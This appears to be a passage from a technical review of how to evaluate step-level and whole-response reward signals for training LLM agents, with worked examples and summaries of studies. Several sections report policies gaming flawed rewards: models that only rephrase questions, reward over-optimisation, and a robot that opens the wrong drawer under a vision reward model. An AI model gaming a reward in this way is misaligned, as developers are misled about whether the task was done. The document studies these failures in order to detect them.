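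The judge's general knowledge may also help, since even without training on the task, it can often identify an invoice folder as a good place to look for invoices. Model size alone can't explain the result, because prompting did better across model sizes. To separate the remaining explanations, researchers could keep the model and its information fixed and change only the question, for instance by asking how likely the agent is to choose an action instead of how much the action would help.

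### What a rank correlation leaves out

Suppose the invoice agent can search four places, and two signals each get one neighbouring pair in the wrong order:

| Place to search | Q-value | Correct rank | Signal A | Signal B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice folder | 0.85 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Mailbox | 0.55 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Archive | 0.50 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Web | 0.05 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Spearman's rank correlation compares the positions of the actions in the two orders:

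ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of actions and d is the difference between an action's two ranks. Both signals misplace two actions by one position, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Both also have a Kendall's correlation of 0.67, because each signal puts five of the six pairs in the right order.

An agent that always takes the highest-ranked action would search the mailbox if it used signal A and the folder if it used signal B. Searching the folder is optimal, and searching the mailbox instead lowers expected success by 0.30. A test of signals for this use should therefore also report the average difference in Q-value between the best action and the action the signal ranks first.

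The lower ranks matter more in training, where a policy learns from the actions it samples. If an agent never tries the folder, signal A is better for it than signal B, because A ranks the other three options perfectly while B wrongly ranks the archive above the mailbox.

Rank correlations also ignore the size of the differences. Scores of 0.90, 0.89, 0.88 and 0.01 would rank the four places perfectly, although the folder would score barely higher than the mailbox. How much this matters depends on how the signal is delivered, because normalisation can greatly enlarge small differences, as it did in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*.

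Ranking actions from different states together can hide much worse errors. Suppose a test covers ten states, from easy to hard, with two actions in each. Both actions in an easier state have higher Q-values than both actions in any harder one. A signal ranks the states in the correct order but scores the worse action higher in each state. In the combined list of 20 actions, each is only one place from its correct position, so Σd² is 20 and Spearman's correlation is 1 − 120/7,980 = 0.98. Yet an agent that followed this signal would choose the wrong action in all ten states. Calculating the correlation separately within each state gives −1.

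### Whose Q-values should be the standard?

A signal can match the reference policy perfectly and still rank actions wrongly for a learner. Suppose an agent has to rename 200 invoices, either by writing a script, which is quick but risky, or by renaming them one by one. The strong reference policy writes a correct script 80% of the time and repairs 75% of its faulty scripts. The learner writes a correct script 30% of the time and never notices a fault. Either agent may run out of steps when renaming by hand.

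| Policy that finishes the task | Q-value of writing a script | Q-value of working by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Strong reference policy | 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Weak learner | 0.30 | 0.70 |

If the learner starts by choosing each method half the time, it succeeds in 50% of attempts. A signal that agrees with the strong policy pushes the learner toward scripts, and its success rate falls toward 30% unless its scripts improve. A signal based on the learner's own Q-values would raise its success rate toward 70%.

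There is still a good argument for using a strong reference policy, because training is meant to make the learner stronger. If the signal also teaches the agent to write and check scripts, the agent may eventually reach 95%, and the strong policy's ranking will then be correct. The learner's initial Q-values would have steered it away from scripts before it learned to write them. But the strong policy gains only 5 points from using a script, while a learner that switches too early loses 40.

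*Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models* (2024) provides some evidence that step values are partly specific to an agent. Its Q-value model was trained on data from an agent based on Phi-3-mini, a small language model. Using the Q-value model to guide that agent's choices doubled performance on WebShop and raised it by 75% on HotPotQA. The Q-value model also helped other agents, but less. The paper attributes the smaller gains to differences between the states and actions of these agents and those in the training data. The other agents' true Q-values may also have differed, in which case even a perfect model of the Phi-3 agent's values would have helped them less.

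### Measuring progress with a second policy

Another approach is to choose the policy behind the Q-values for how much it can teach the learner. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that a step's score should be the change it makes to the probability of success. They measure this change under a separate policy, the prover, which finishes the task in place of the policy being trained. If μ is the prover and π is the policy being trained, the score is the prover's advantage, Aμ, and training combines it with the outcome reward:

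effective reward = Qπ(s, a) + α · Aμ(s, a)

The number α sets the weight of the prover's score. Qπ comes from the outcome reward, so the policy still learns from its own results.

Using advantages instead of Q-values doesn't change the order of actions within a state, but it matters when an algorithm compares steps from different states. Beam search does this when it extends several partial solutions and keeps only the most promising. In an example from Setlur and colleagues, one step from a promising state lowers the chance of success by 0.05, while another step from a less promising state raises it by 0.20. A search that ranks steps only by Q-value keeps the harmful step instead of the helpful one.

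The case for a separate prover starts from what the policy's own advantages can add. The outcome reward already pushes the policy in the direction of those advantages, so on average adding them again only makes the updates larger. (With few rollouts, good estimates of the policy's own advantages could still reduce noise, so this doesn't make them useless in practice.)

A very weak prover fails after almost any step, and a very strong one succeeds after almost any step, so neither shows which steps helped. For example, if the policy just restates the question, a strong prover can still solve the problem, and its probability of success doesn't change. Using a strong prover's Q-values as rewards is worse, because a useless step then earns nearly the maximum reward. When Setlur and colleagues tried this, the trained policies only rephrased the question.

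One way to build stronger provers is to let the policy make K attempts and keep a correct one if there is one. If a single attempt succeeds with probability Qπ, the best of K succeeds with probability

Qμ = 1 − (1 − Qπ)ᴷ

Suppose the policy solves a hard problem 30% of the time after a good step and 10% after a poor one. The table shows how K changes the gap between these two steps, and the gap between the invoice agent's folder search and mailbox search.

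| K | After the good step | After the poor step | Gap | Gap between invoice searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| 32 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

With four attempts, the gap doubles on the hard problem but nearly disappears on the easier invoice task. The best prover therefore depends on how often the policy already succeeds.

A large gap isn't enough, since the prover might favour steps that the policy can't follow up. Setlur and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much the policy improves in one idealised update. The bound depends on two quantities, both averaged over the actions that the policy takes:

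spread = Var[Aμ(s, a)]

agreement = E[Aμ(s, a) · Aπ(s, a)]

More spread raises the guaranteed improvement, and strong disagreement lowers it. For the learner that chooses between scripts and manual work half the time each, three possible provers compare as follows:

| Prover | Q-value of script | Q-value of working by hand | Spread | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The learner itself | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
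| A middling agent | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.051 | 0.045 |
| The strong policy | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.001 | −0.005 |

Although the strong policy performs the task best, it is the worst prover for this learner. Setlur and colleagues also show that a prover weaker than the policy being trained can help, as long as it distinguishes between that policy's steps and doesn't disagree with the policy too much.

They first tested the idea using exact advantages in a toy task where the policy had to produce a hidden sequence of tokens. Only provers of intermediate strength helped. They then fine-tuned 2B, 9B and 27B Gemma models on MATH and trained verifiers to predict the advantages of different provers. For beam search with the 2B model, a best-of-4 prover did better than best-of-2 or best-of-32. For the 27B model, the 9B model was a better prover than the 27B model itself.

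In reinforcement learning, adding the predicted advantages improved accuracy by more than 7% over outcome rewards alone, and training reached the same accuracy about six times faster. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked better than the 9-billion-parameter one for training both the 2- and the 9-billion-parameter models, although both models soon became stronger than the smaller prover. Those runs compared only these two provers, and only on math problems, so the results don't establish how strong a prover should be for agents.

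These results affect how QVal's scores should be read. A strong reference policy is a reasonable standard for testing whether a signal identifies what a competent agent should do, but a signal that passes can still work poorly for training a weak policy, because the two policies may need different next steps. Checking a signal against both a strong policy and the intended learner would show where their rankings conflict.

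Very strong reference policies also make the standard harder to measure. In the best-of-K table, the good step ranks above the poor one at every K, so exact Q-values would always give the same rank correlation, but sampled Q-values might not. If the reference policy succeeds 76% of the time after the good step and 34% after the poor one, about 10 continuations from each are enough for the difference to reach two standard errors. If the rates are nearly 100% and 97%, about 110 are needed. With fewer continuations, the measured order of such pairs will often be due to chance, and even a perfect signal will appear to rank some of them wrongly. Researchers can reduce this problem by leaving out pairs whose Q-values are too close to separate, or by giving them less weight.

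### Reading advantages from a trained model

Progress advantage, the signal that *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* introduces, needs no prover and no sampled continuations. It compares a model after reinforcement learning with the anchor, the earlier model that the training penalised it for moving away from. (The paper calls the anchor a reference policy, but it isn't the source of the Q-values here.) In each state, this training looks for the probabilities that maximise

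Σₐ π(a | s) · [Q(s, a) − β log( π(a | s) / π_anchor(a | s) )]

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The solution raises the probability of actions with high Q-values:

π*(a | s) = π_anchor(a | s) · exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / β )

Here V(s) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives the signal:

β log( π*(a | s) / π_anchor(a | s) ) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Suppose the anchor searches the folder or the mailbox half the time each, β is 0.2, and the Q-values are 0.85 for the folder and 0.55 for the mailbox. The trained model then searches the folder 82% of the time. The signal is 0.2 × ln(0.82/0.50) ≈ +0.10 for the folder and 0.2 × ln(0.18/0.50) ≈ −0.20 for the mailbox. The difference is 0.30, which equals the difference in Q-values.

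The signal is only approximately an action's merit relative to the average action, which is how the paper describes it. A true advantage averages zero under the trained model, but in the example the signal averages +0.04 because V(s) includes the penalty for leaving the anchor. This offset doesn't change the order of actions within a state, but it can affect comparisons between states.

The formula also works when the environment is random, because a Q-value already averages over the possible results of an action. Earlier methods used similar ratios to recover the reward itself, which requires each action to have a predictable result.

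The derivation assumes that training found the optimal policy for its penalised objective. According to the paper, this is hard to check for public models because their developers rarely release full training details. The Q-values are also specific to the reward the developer used, so if training rewarded politeness as well as task success, the signal will favour polite actions.

Many training methods clip how far probabilities can move instead of using an explicit penalty. The paper argues that clipping implies a similar constraint, and proves that two policies are close if the ratio of their probabilities stays near 1 for every action. But closeness alone doesn't produce the exponential formula above. Clipping also usually limits change only relative to the previous round of updates, so changes can compound, and ten increases of 20% would multiply a probability by 6.2.

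The paper's first test used progress advantage to choose among eight attempts at each task. The table shows average success rates on four agent benchmarks.

| Method | Gemma4-4B (%) | Qwen3.5-9B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, always taking the most likely token | 33.4 | 54.6 |
| Average of the eight attempts | 33.1 | 54.7 |
| Choice by ThinkPRM-14B, a trained PRM | 33.6 | 54.9 |
| Choice by progress advantage | 38.8 | 62.1 |
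| Perfect choice | 45.4 | 67.5 |

Progress advantage beat the trained PRM on both models without extra training. Its lead over a single most-likely attempt came entirely from WebShop and the airline tasks in τ²-Bench. It matched that baseline on BFCL and did worse on AgentDojo, another test of tool use. The airline set has only 50 tasks, so the gains of 14 and 12 points there amount to seven and six tasks.

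Another test measured how well progress advantage distinguishes successful attempts from failed ones. It used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, where guessing gives 0.5. On airline tasks, progress advantage scored between 0.72 and 0.87 for four models and beat a prompted Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge on three of them. On retail tasks, the judge scored higher on three of the four, with 0.85 to 0.90 against 0.68 to 0.72. This fits QVal's finding that prompting is a strong baseline, although the judge was probably much more capable than the models that supplied the probabilities for progress advantage.

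Both tests evaluate whole attempts. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* also reports a step-level test on Who & When, a set of failed attempts by groups of agents with the decisive mistake marked. On the hand-crafted part of the set, choosing the step with the lowest progress advantage identified the mistake almost as accurately as AgenTracer, a model trained for this task. This is evidence that the signal can find serious errors, but the test doesn't measure whether the signal ranks acceptable actions correctly.

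A wrong anchor can remove much of the benefit. Developers seldom release every intermediate model, so the main tests used public checkpoints that may not have been the true anchors. To measure the effect of a wrong anchor, the paper reports an experiment that trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on two puzzle games, where the true anchor is known. In Sokoban, which has no randomness, the test used the signal to choose among 128 attempts at each of 64 puzzles. The choice was a successful attempt every time with the true anchor, but only 4.1 points better than random with the earlier base model as the anchor. Using the average of the base and final models' parameters as the anchor recovered about 60% of the difference.

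In FrozenLake, where each move goes as intended only 80% of the time, all three anchors gave similar gains and fell far short of perfect selection. Some of that shortfall would exist even with exact advantages. If two agents make the same good move and one slips into a hole, the move has the same advantage in both attempts, but only one attempt can still succeed. Choosing among finished attempts therefore penalises a signal for ignoring luck, even though a score for actions should ignore it.

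Sokoban would allow a more direct test. Researchers could restore a position, let the trained model finish the puzzle many times after each possible move, and check whether moves with higher progress advantage lead to success more often.

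## Does a good direct score predict good training?

A direct score helps in choosing a training signal only if better-scoring signals tend to produce better policies. Predictive validity is the extent to which they do. Researchers measure it by scoring many signals directly, training a policy on each under the same conditions, and correlating the scores with the policies' performance.

Most of this evidence comes from reward models that give each complete response a single score. These models learn from pairs of responses in which a person or program preferred one to the other. They are a simpler case than dense signals because the credit doesn't have to be divided between steps.

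### Studies of whole-response reward models

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, made ten reward models from the same Llama 3 model by flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. They treated each model in turn as the "golden" reward, standing in for what people really want, and the other nine as imperfect proxies, which gives 90 pairs. The direct score was accuracy, the share of response pairs in which the proxy prefers the same response as the golden model. The training result was the share of the possible improvement that a policy achieved when it learned from the proxy:

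(J(proxy) − J(start)) / (J(golden) − J(start))

Here J is a policy's average golden reward. If J is 2 for the starting policy, 6 for a policy trained on the golden reward, and 5 for one trained on the proxy, the result is 3/4.

Accuracy had a Pearson correlation of 0.75 with this result for best-of-N selection and 0.64 for PPO. Proxies with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different policies. When Wen and colleagues chose the most accurate proxy for PPO, the resulting policy had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.52, about the same as always picking the second-best of nine. The 90 pairs come from only ten reward models, so they carry much less information than 90 independent pairs would. Randomly flipped labels also produce simpler errors than those of most real reward models.

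*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) used real people instead of a golden model. Nine leading reward models each chose between responses that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had written to 8,000 prompts. Frick and colleagues then trained a copy of Llama on each set of choices with DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), which makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous models, cast 12,190 votes on the trained models.

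The new benchmark's scores correlated at 0.77 with the votes, and plain accuracy on human preferences was the best predictor. RewardBench, an older and widely used test, correlated negatively with the votes. Larger reward models did not reliably produce better policies either. The largest, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-ranked of the nine policies, and one with 7 billion produced the third best. But with only nine models, the 95% confidence interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.22 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also examined dozens of combinations of metric and subject area, so the best result is probably due in part to luck.

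Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) used many more reward models in *RewardBench 2*. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, and in most areas the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with performance in best-of-16 selection. This correlation is strong, but the two tests are similar, since both require a reward model to find a good response in a fixed set.

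Malik and colleagues also used PPO to train one policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with rewards from 17 of the reward models. Each run took two days on 16 GPUs (768 GPU-hours), whereas scoring an average 8-billion-parameter reward model on the benchmark takes about eight minutes. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks.

Nine of the 17 reward models came from the same line of models as the policy and had learned from similar prompts. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. Five other reward models, which had a different starting model or different training prompts, scored 65.6 to 72.9 on the benchmark, but their policies reached only 54.5 to 58.5. The reward model with the highest benchmark score was also the best of the 17 at selecting responses, but the policy trained with it was barely better than the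 untrained one. Malik and colleagues deliberately made the last three reward models bad by training them on flipped preferences.

The correlation for PPO therefore depends on which reward models are included. These figures are calculated from the 17 sets of scores that Malik and colleagues published.

| Reward models included | Correlation with best-of-16 | Correlation with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
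| Without the 3 deliberately bad ones | 0.66 | −0.72 |
| Only the 9 that match the policy | 0.72 | −0.26 |

Removing the three bad models reverses the sign of the PPO correlation without changing its size. The benchmark can distinguish broken reward models from working ones, but developers usually have to choose between working ones, and it did not help with that choice for PPO.

The correlations are negative because the five mismatched models, which gave worse results, happen to have high benchmark scores, not because accuracy is harmful. The nine matching models' results barely differ, so there is little for the benchmark to predict. All three reward models with a different starting model came from Llama 8B Instruct, so the worse results might be specific to that model. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to a model related to their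 own policy, instead of using the high-scoring model itself.

### Why an accurate reward can teach slowly

A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order of its scores, but how fast a policy learns from it also depends on how far apart those scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that if the reward varies little across the responses a policy produces, the training objective is nearly flat and the policy improves slowly, however accurate the reward model is.

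A single choice shows the reason. A policy typically stores a number called a logit for each action and turns the logits into probabilities. An exact policy-gradient step changes the logit of action a in proportion to π(a)(r(a) − r̄), where r̄ is the policy's average reward. The squared length of that change, before multiplying by the step size, is

Σ π(a)² (r(a) − r̄)² ≤ Σ π(a) (r(a) − r̄)² = Var(r)

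The inequality holds because squaring a probability never makes it larger. The length of the update is therefore at most the step size times the standard deviation of the reward.

Suppose the invoice agent chooses each of four places to search 25% of the time, and two signals score them as follows:

| Place to search | True Q-value | Signal C | Signal D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice folder | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.90 |
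| Mailbox | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Archive | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Web | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.10 |

Signal C orders all six pairs correctly. Signal D puts the mailbox and the archive in the wrong order, so its accuracy is 83%. But the standard deviation of the scores is 0.011 for C and 0.29 for D. The agent's success rate starts at 0.49. After five exact updates with a step size of 4, it is 0.78 with D, the less accurate signal, and 0.50 with C.

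With enough training, both signals would lead the agent to the folder. A developer could also multiply C's scores by 26, and GRPO's normalisation does something similar automatically. But real scores contain errors, and multiplying the scores multiplies the errors too. A random error of 0.05 in C's scores would be larger than the differences between the four places, and rescaling would not change that.

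The variance also depends on the policy. Suppose a third signal scores the four places 0.90, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.10. The standard deviation is 0.28 for the agent that tries all four equally often, but close to 0.005 for an agent that nearly always chooses between the mailbox and the archive. The first agent would learn quickly from this accurate signal and the second very slowly, so no single benchmark score can describe how useful the signal is for training both.

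*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* also notes that benchmarks mostly use responses from other models, whereas training applies a reward only to the policy's own responses. Benchmark accuracy can therefore be misleading even before training changes the policy.

### Training moves the policy away from the test set

Training makes a reward model's mistakes more common, so the measured reward can keep rising after the true reward has levelled off or started to fall. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

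*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured it by using one reward model as the true, or gold, reward and optimising against proxies for it. The study expressed the gold reward as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the new policy and the original one. KL divergence measures how far the probabilities have moved. The fitted curves were

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

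reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficient α describes how much the policy gains at first, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors offset those gains. Both coefficients differ between reward models and between the two methods.

Two reward models can change places as optimisation continues. Suppose X has α = 1 and β = 0.25, and Y has α = 0.8 and β = 0.1. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N, which gives these gold rewards:

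| Responses sampled | Reward model X | Reward model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 1.35 |

Reward model X is better than reward model Y for choosing among four responses, but Y is better for choosing among a hundred. When choosing among a thousand, X picks worse responses than it does from some smaller number. A direct test that gave each reward model a single score would rank X and Y the same way for four responses as for a hundred, so it would be wrong about at least one of them.

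Reinforcement learning needed more KL divergence than best-of-N to improve the policy and to over-optimise it, but the relationship between proxy and gold scores was similar for the two methods. This gives some support to using best-of-N, which takes less compute, to preview the effects of over-optimisation. However, Malik and colleagues found that the reward models that were best at selecting responses were poor rewards for PPO, which is a reason not to rely on best-of-N alone.

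*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) extends the law to include the amount of preference data used to train the proxy. The study used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and its formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results. The formula held for best-of-N and for policy tilting, which reweights the original policy's responses to favour those with high proxy scores. Researchers can use such a law to forecast how much optimisation a reward model will withstand, but they need a gold reward to fit it.

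Direct tests can partly allow for over-optimisation by including the kind of response that training will produce. Wen and colleagues built test sets from responses of different quality. For best-of-N, the best predictor of results was accuracy at telling middling responses from poor ones. For PPO, it was accuracy at telling top responses from middling ones, probably because PPO moves the policy further toward high-reward responses. Which model wrote the responses mattered less, and using responses from the untrained policy itself did not consistently improve the predictions.

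### When a reward passes both tests

In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a failure that both direct and downstream evaluation missed. They trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using rewards from Robometer, a model that uses camera images to assess whether the robot has followed its instruction. In their main experiment, success rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but the share of attempts in which the robot opened the upper drawer instead rose by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When they trained on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete, success rose by 13.9 points and these wrong-object failures rose by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error.

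The effect also appeared on a physical robot. Wrong-object failures made up 8.3% of trials before training, 24.2% after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training with the simulator's record. Robometer would have looked like a good training signal to anyone who checked only the success rate.

Robometer had also passed the direct test. On the untrained policy's attempts, its AUROC for separating successes from failures was 0.850. But for separating successes from wrong-object failures alone, it was 0.539, barely better than guessing. The overall figure is a weighted average over the two kinds of failure. Wrong-object failures were about 17% of all failures, and Robometer separated successes from the rest with an AUROC of about 0.91:

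0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85

The easy cases hid the hard ones. In most failures the robot made little progress, and Robometer gave these low scores.

To explain why training made the wrong-object failures more common, Luo and colleagues apply the formula behind progress advantage to whole attempts:

π_new(attempt) ∝ π_old(attempt) · exp(r(attempt)/β)

When the penalty for leaving the old policy is strong, a type of attempt becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all attempts. Robometer's average was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures such as opening the wrong drawer, and 0.32 overall, which implies about 0.18 for other failures. As a simplified illustration, suppose every attempt gets the average score for its type and the penalty weight β is 0.5. Successes then rise from 17% to 30% of attempts, and other failures fall from 69% to 47%. Wrong-object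 failures rise from 14% to 23%, even though they score lower than successes.

Developers can therefore run a check before training. They collect attempts from the initial policy, label those with the type of failure they are worried about, and score every attempt with the reward model. If the attempts with that failure score higher on average than the attempts they compete with, developers should expect training to make the failure more common. The check took 120 to 512 attempts in these studies, compared with 5,040 for one training run.

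A second task shows why the competing attempts matter. The robot had to stack a red cube on a block while ignoring a similar cube. The initial policy chose a cube by its position, so wrong stacks mostly took the place of correct ones. In one arrangement, Robometer gave wrong stacks an average score of 0.67 and correct stacks 0.55. The check therefore predicted a problem, and training raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69%. In two other arrangements, the check predicted no problem, and wrong stacks fell from 18% to 0%.

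The check was right in all nine studies, and Luo and colleagues made seven of the predictions before training. The studies share two tasks and a few reward models, so the nine results are not independent. In a more restricted experiment, training could only choose among fixed sources of randomness for the robot's movements. Across the drawer settings with Robometer in that experiment, the measured change in wrong-object failures had a correlation of 0.80 with the gap between the wrong-object average and the overall average, but only 0.10 with the AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures.

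The main limit of this check is that someone has to know which failure to look for. The initial policy must also produce that failure often enough to give a reliable average, so the check would miss a trick that the policy discovers only during training.

### The case for retraining tests

Another way to test a reward is to train a new policy on it. Many reward-learning methods train a policy alongside the reward, and researchers often report how well that policy behaves. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) call this policy the sampler in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They froze the finished reward, trained a new policy (the relearner) on it from scratch, and measured both policies with the true reward.

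In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, McKinney and colleagues varied how long the sampler trained between rounds of collecting preferences, keeping the number of preferences the same. More training gave a better sampler but a worse relearner. They suggest that a well-trained sampler mostly produces good attempts, so the reward model is trained on few examples of bad or mediocre running. It then gives poor guidance to a new policy, which starts out running badly. They did ten reward-learning runs per setting, with five relearners for each. The effect did not clearly appear in their small grid worlds.

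A different weakness appeared in one of those grid worlds, where the agent earns reward by staying in an inner room. The sampler rarely left the room, so the preference data contained little about the outside. Some learned rewards gave high scores to places outside, and new agents trained on them went there and earned almost nothing. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five reward models, every new agent did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers did about equally well with one reward model or five, so their performance did not show that averaging helped the new agents.

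McKinney and colleagues conclude that researchers should report more retraining tests. This is a good argument against judging a reward model by its accuracy on its training data, which would contain few of the states where the reward was wrong. A new policy may reach those states and reveal the error. In the grid worlds, they also calculated the best policy for each reward exactly (with some randomness built in), so unstable training could not have caused the failures there.

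Direct evaluation can still detect this problem. In Gleave and colleagues' maze, EPIC measured large distances between the true reward and the rewards that failed in this way. But that required knowing the true reward, whereas a retraining test requires only a way to judge the new policy's behaviour.

Retraining tests are especially relevant to dense signals that keep changing during training, such as the PRM in PRIME. By the end of a run, that PRM has adapted to a policy that already solves many problems. Cui and colleagues' results show that the PRM and policy work well together, but not that the final PRM could train a new model from scratch. A developer who wants to reuse the PRM this way should test it separately.

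### What is known about step-level signals

There is much less evidence on dense signals. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* reports both direct measurements and training results for agents that operate desktop software. Its method divides an attempt into groups of actions with a common subgoal, scores each action and each group from 0 to 1, and multiplies the two scores. A well-executed action that scores 0.8 receives 0.32 if its group contributes little and scores 0.4.

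The study compares this signal with SeekJudge, an existing step-level judge. The direct test, CUAStepBench, labels every step of an attempt as right or wrong. The training test uses GRPO to train UI-TARS-1.5-7B on three applications from OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a real desktop.

| Signal | Wrong steps found (%) | Flagged steps that were wrong (%) | F1 | OSWorld success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
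| Outcome reward only | n/a | n/a | n/a | 30.4 |
| SeekJudge added | 30.8 | 44.0 | 36.3 | 31.4 |
| Adaptive groups added | 57.2 | 30.6 | 39.9 | 34.5 |

The signal with the better F1 also trained the better agent. But with only two signals, the rankings would agree half the time by chance. The direct scores are for the version of SeekJudge that uses the same underlying model as the new method. The study doesn't specify whether the training run used that version or a smaller one that scored 38.1. The success rates are averages over three runs, and the percentages are consistent with about 47 tasks per application, so the 3.1-point lead over SeekJudge is about four tasks.

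The two signals also make different mistakes. For every 100 wrong steps, the new method flags about 187 steps, of which 57 are actually wrong. SeekJudge flags 70, of which 31 are wrong. The new method raises far more false alarms but trained the better agent, which might mean that missing a mistake does more harm than penalising a good step. It might also mean that the graded scores contain useful information that a two-label test ignores. One comparison can't settle this, but it is a reason to report missed mistakes and false alarms alongside F1.

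In *Is PRM Necessary?*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a PRM only to choose among answers from strong reasoning models. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM has an F1 of 78.3 on *ProcessBench*. When it chose among 64 answers from QwQ-32B or DeepSeek-R1 to problems from three mathematics competitions, it scored exactly the same as majority voting in all six combinations of model and competition. With fewer answers, it sometimes did slightly better and sometimes slightly worse.

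QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 judge steps better than the PRM, with F1 scores of 83.7 and 83.5. When each model chose among its own 64 answers, the two together solved four more problems than majority voting did, out of a combined 156. So the order of the direct scores matched the order of the results, but the benefit was small.

Averages also hid poor performance on the hardest problems. On one competition problem, QwQ-32B judged 55 of 64 solutions correct, but only two of those 55 were. Training most needs a second signal on problems that the policy nearly always gets wrong, and a judge with a high average F1 can still be unreliable on them.

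Feng and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on outcome rewards alone and found that its F1 on *ProcessBench* rose along with its accuracy. A PRM may therefore give a policy less information as the policy improves, even if the PRM's direct score stays the same. They never trained a policy on a PRM, so their results don't show that PRMs are unnecessary for training, though the title might suggest it.

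Neither study trains policies on a wide range of step-level signals and correlates the results with direct scores, so neither gives a figure for dense signals comparable to Malik and colleagues' 0.87 or Wen and colleagues' 0.64.

Accuracy can fail for the same reasons with step-level scores, which can vary too little across the policy's own actions, be wrong about actions that become common during training, or rate a particular mistake above the actions it replaces. One reward in *CRITICHACK* was dense, since it gave the robot credit for predicted progress and subtracted a small penalty at each step. The check correctly predicted that this reward would increase wrong-object failures.

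The correlations found for whole-response reward models are less likely to carry over to dense signals. A whole-response reward model usually supplies the entire reward, apart from a KL penalty, whereas developers often add a dense signal to an outcome reward that is already reliable. The outcome reward limits both how much a bad signal can harm training and how much a good one can improve it, so the differences between signals are smaller and harder to predict. Results with dense signals also depend on how the signal is delivered.

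A proper study of dense signals would need to account for noise between training runs. Suppose the true gains from different signals have a standard deviation of 2 points, and results from repeated runs with the same signal also have a standard deviation of 2 points. Half the variance in single-run results is then noise, and even a perfect direct measure would have an expected correlation of only √0.5 ≈ 0.71 with those results. A measure that correlates at 0.7 with the true gains would have an expected correlation of about 0.5 with single-run results.

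Detecting a correlation of 0.5 with 80% probability takes about 30 signals with one training run each. With four runs per signal, about 18 signals would be enough, but that would take 72 runs, so adding signals is more efficient than repeating runs. If each run took 89 GPU-hours, as in ProbePO's equal-time comparison, 30 runs would need about 2,700 GPU-hours, compared with about 13,000 for Malik and colleagues' 17 PPO runs. The 21 signals that Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues have already scored would be a good start, although the correlation would apply only to the base model, tasks and signal delivery used in the training runs.
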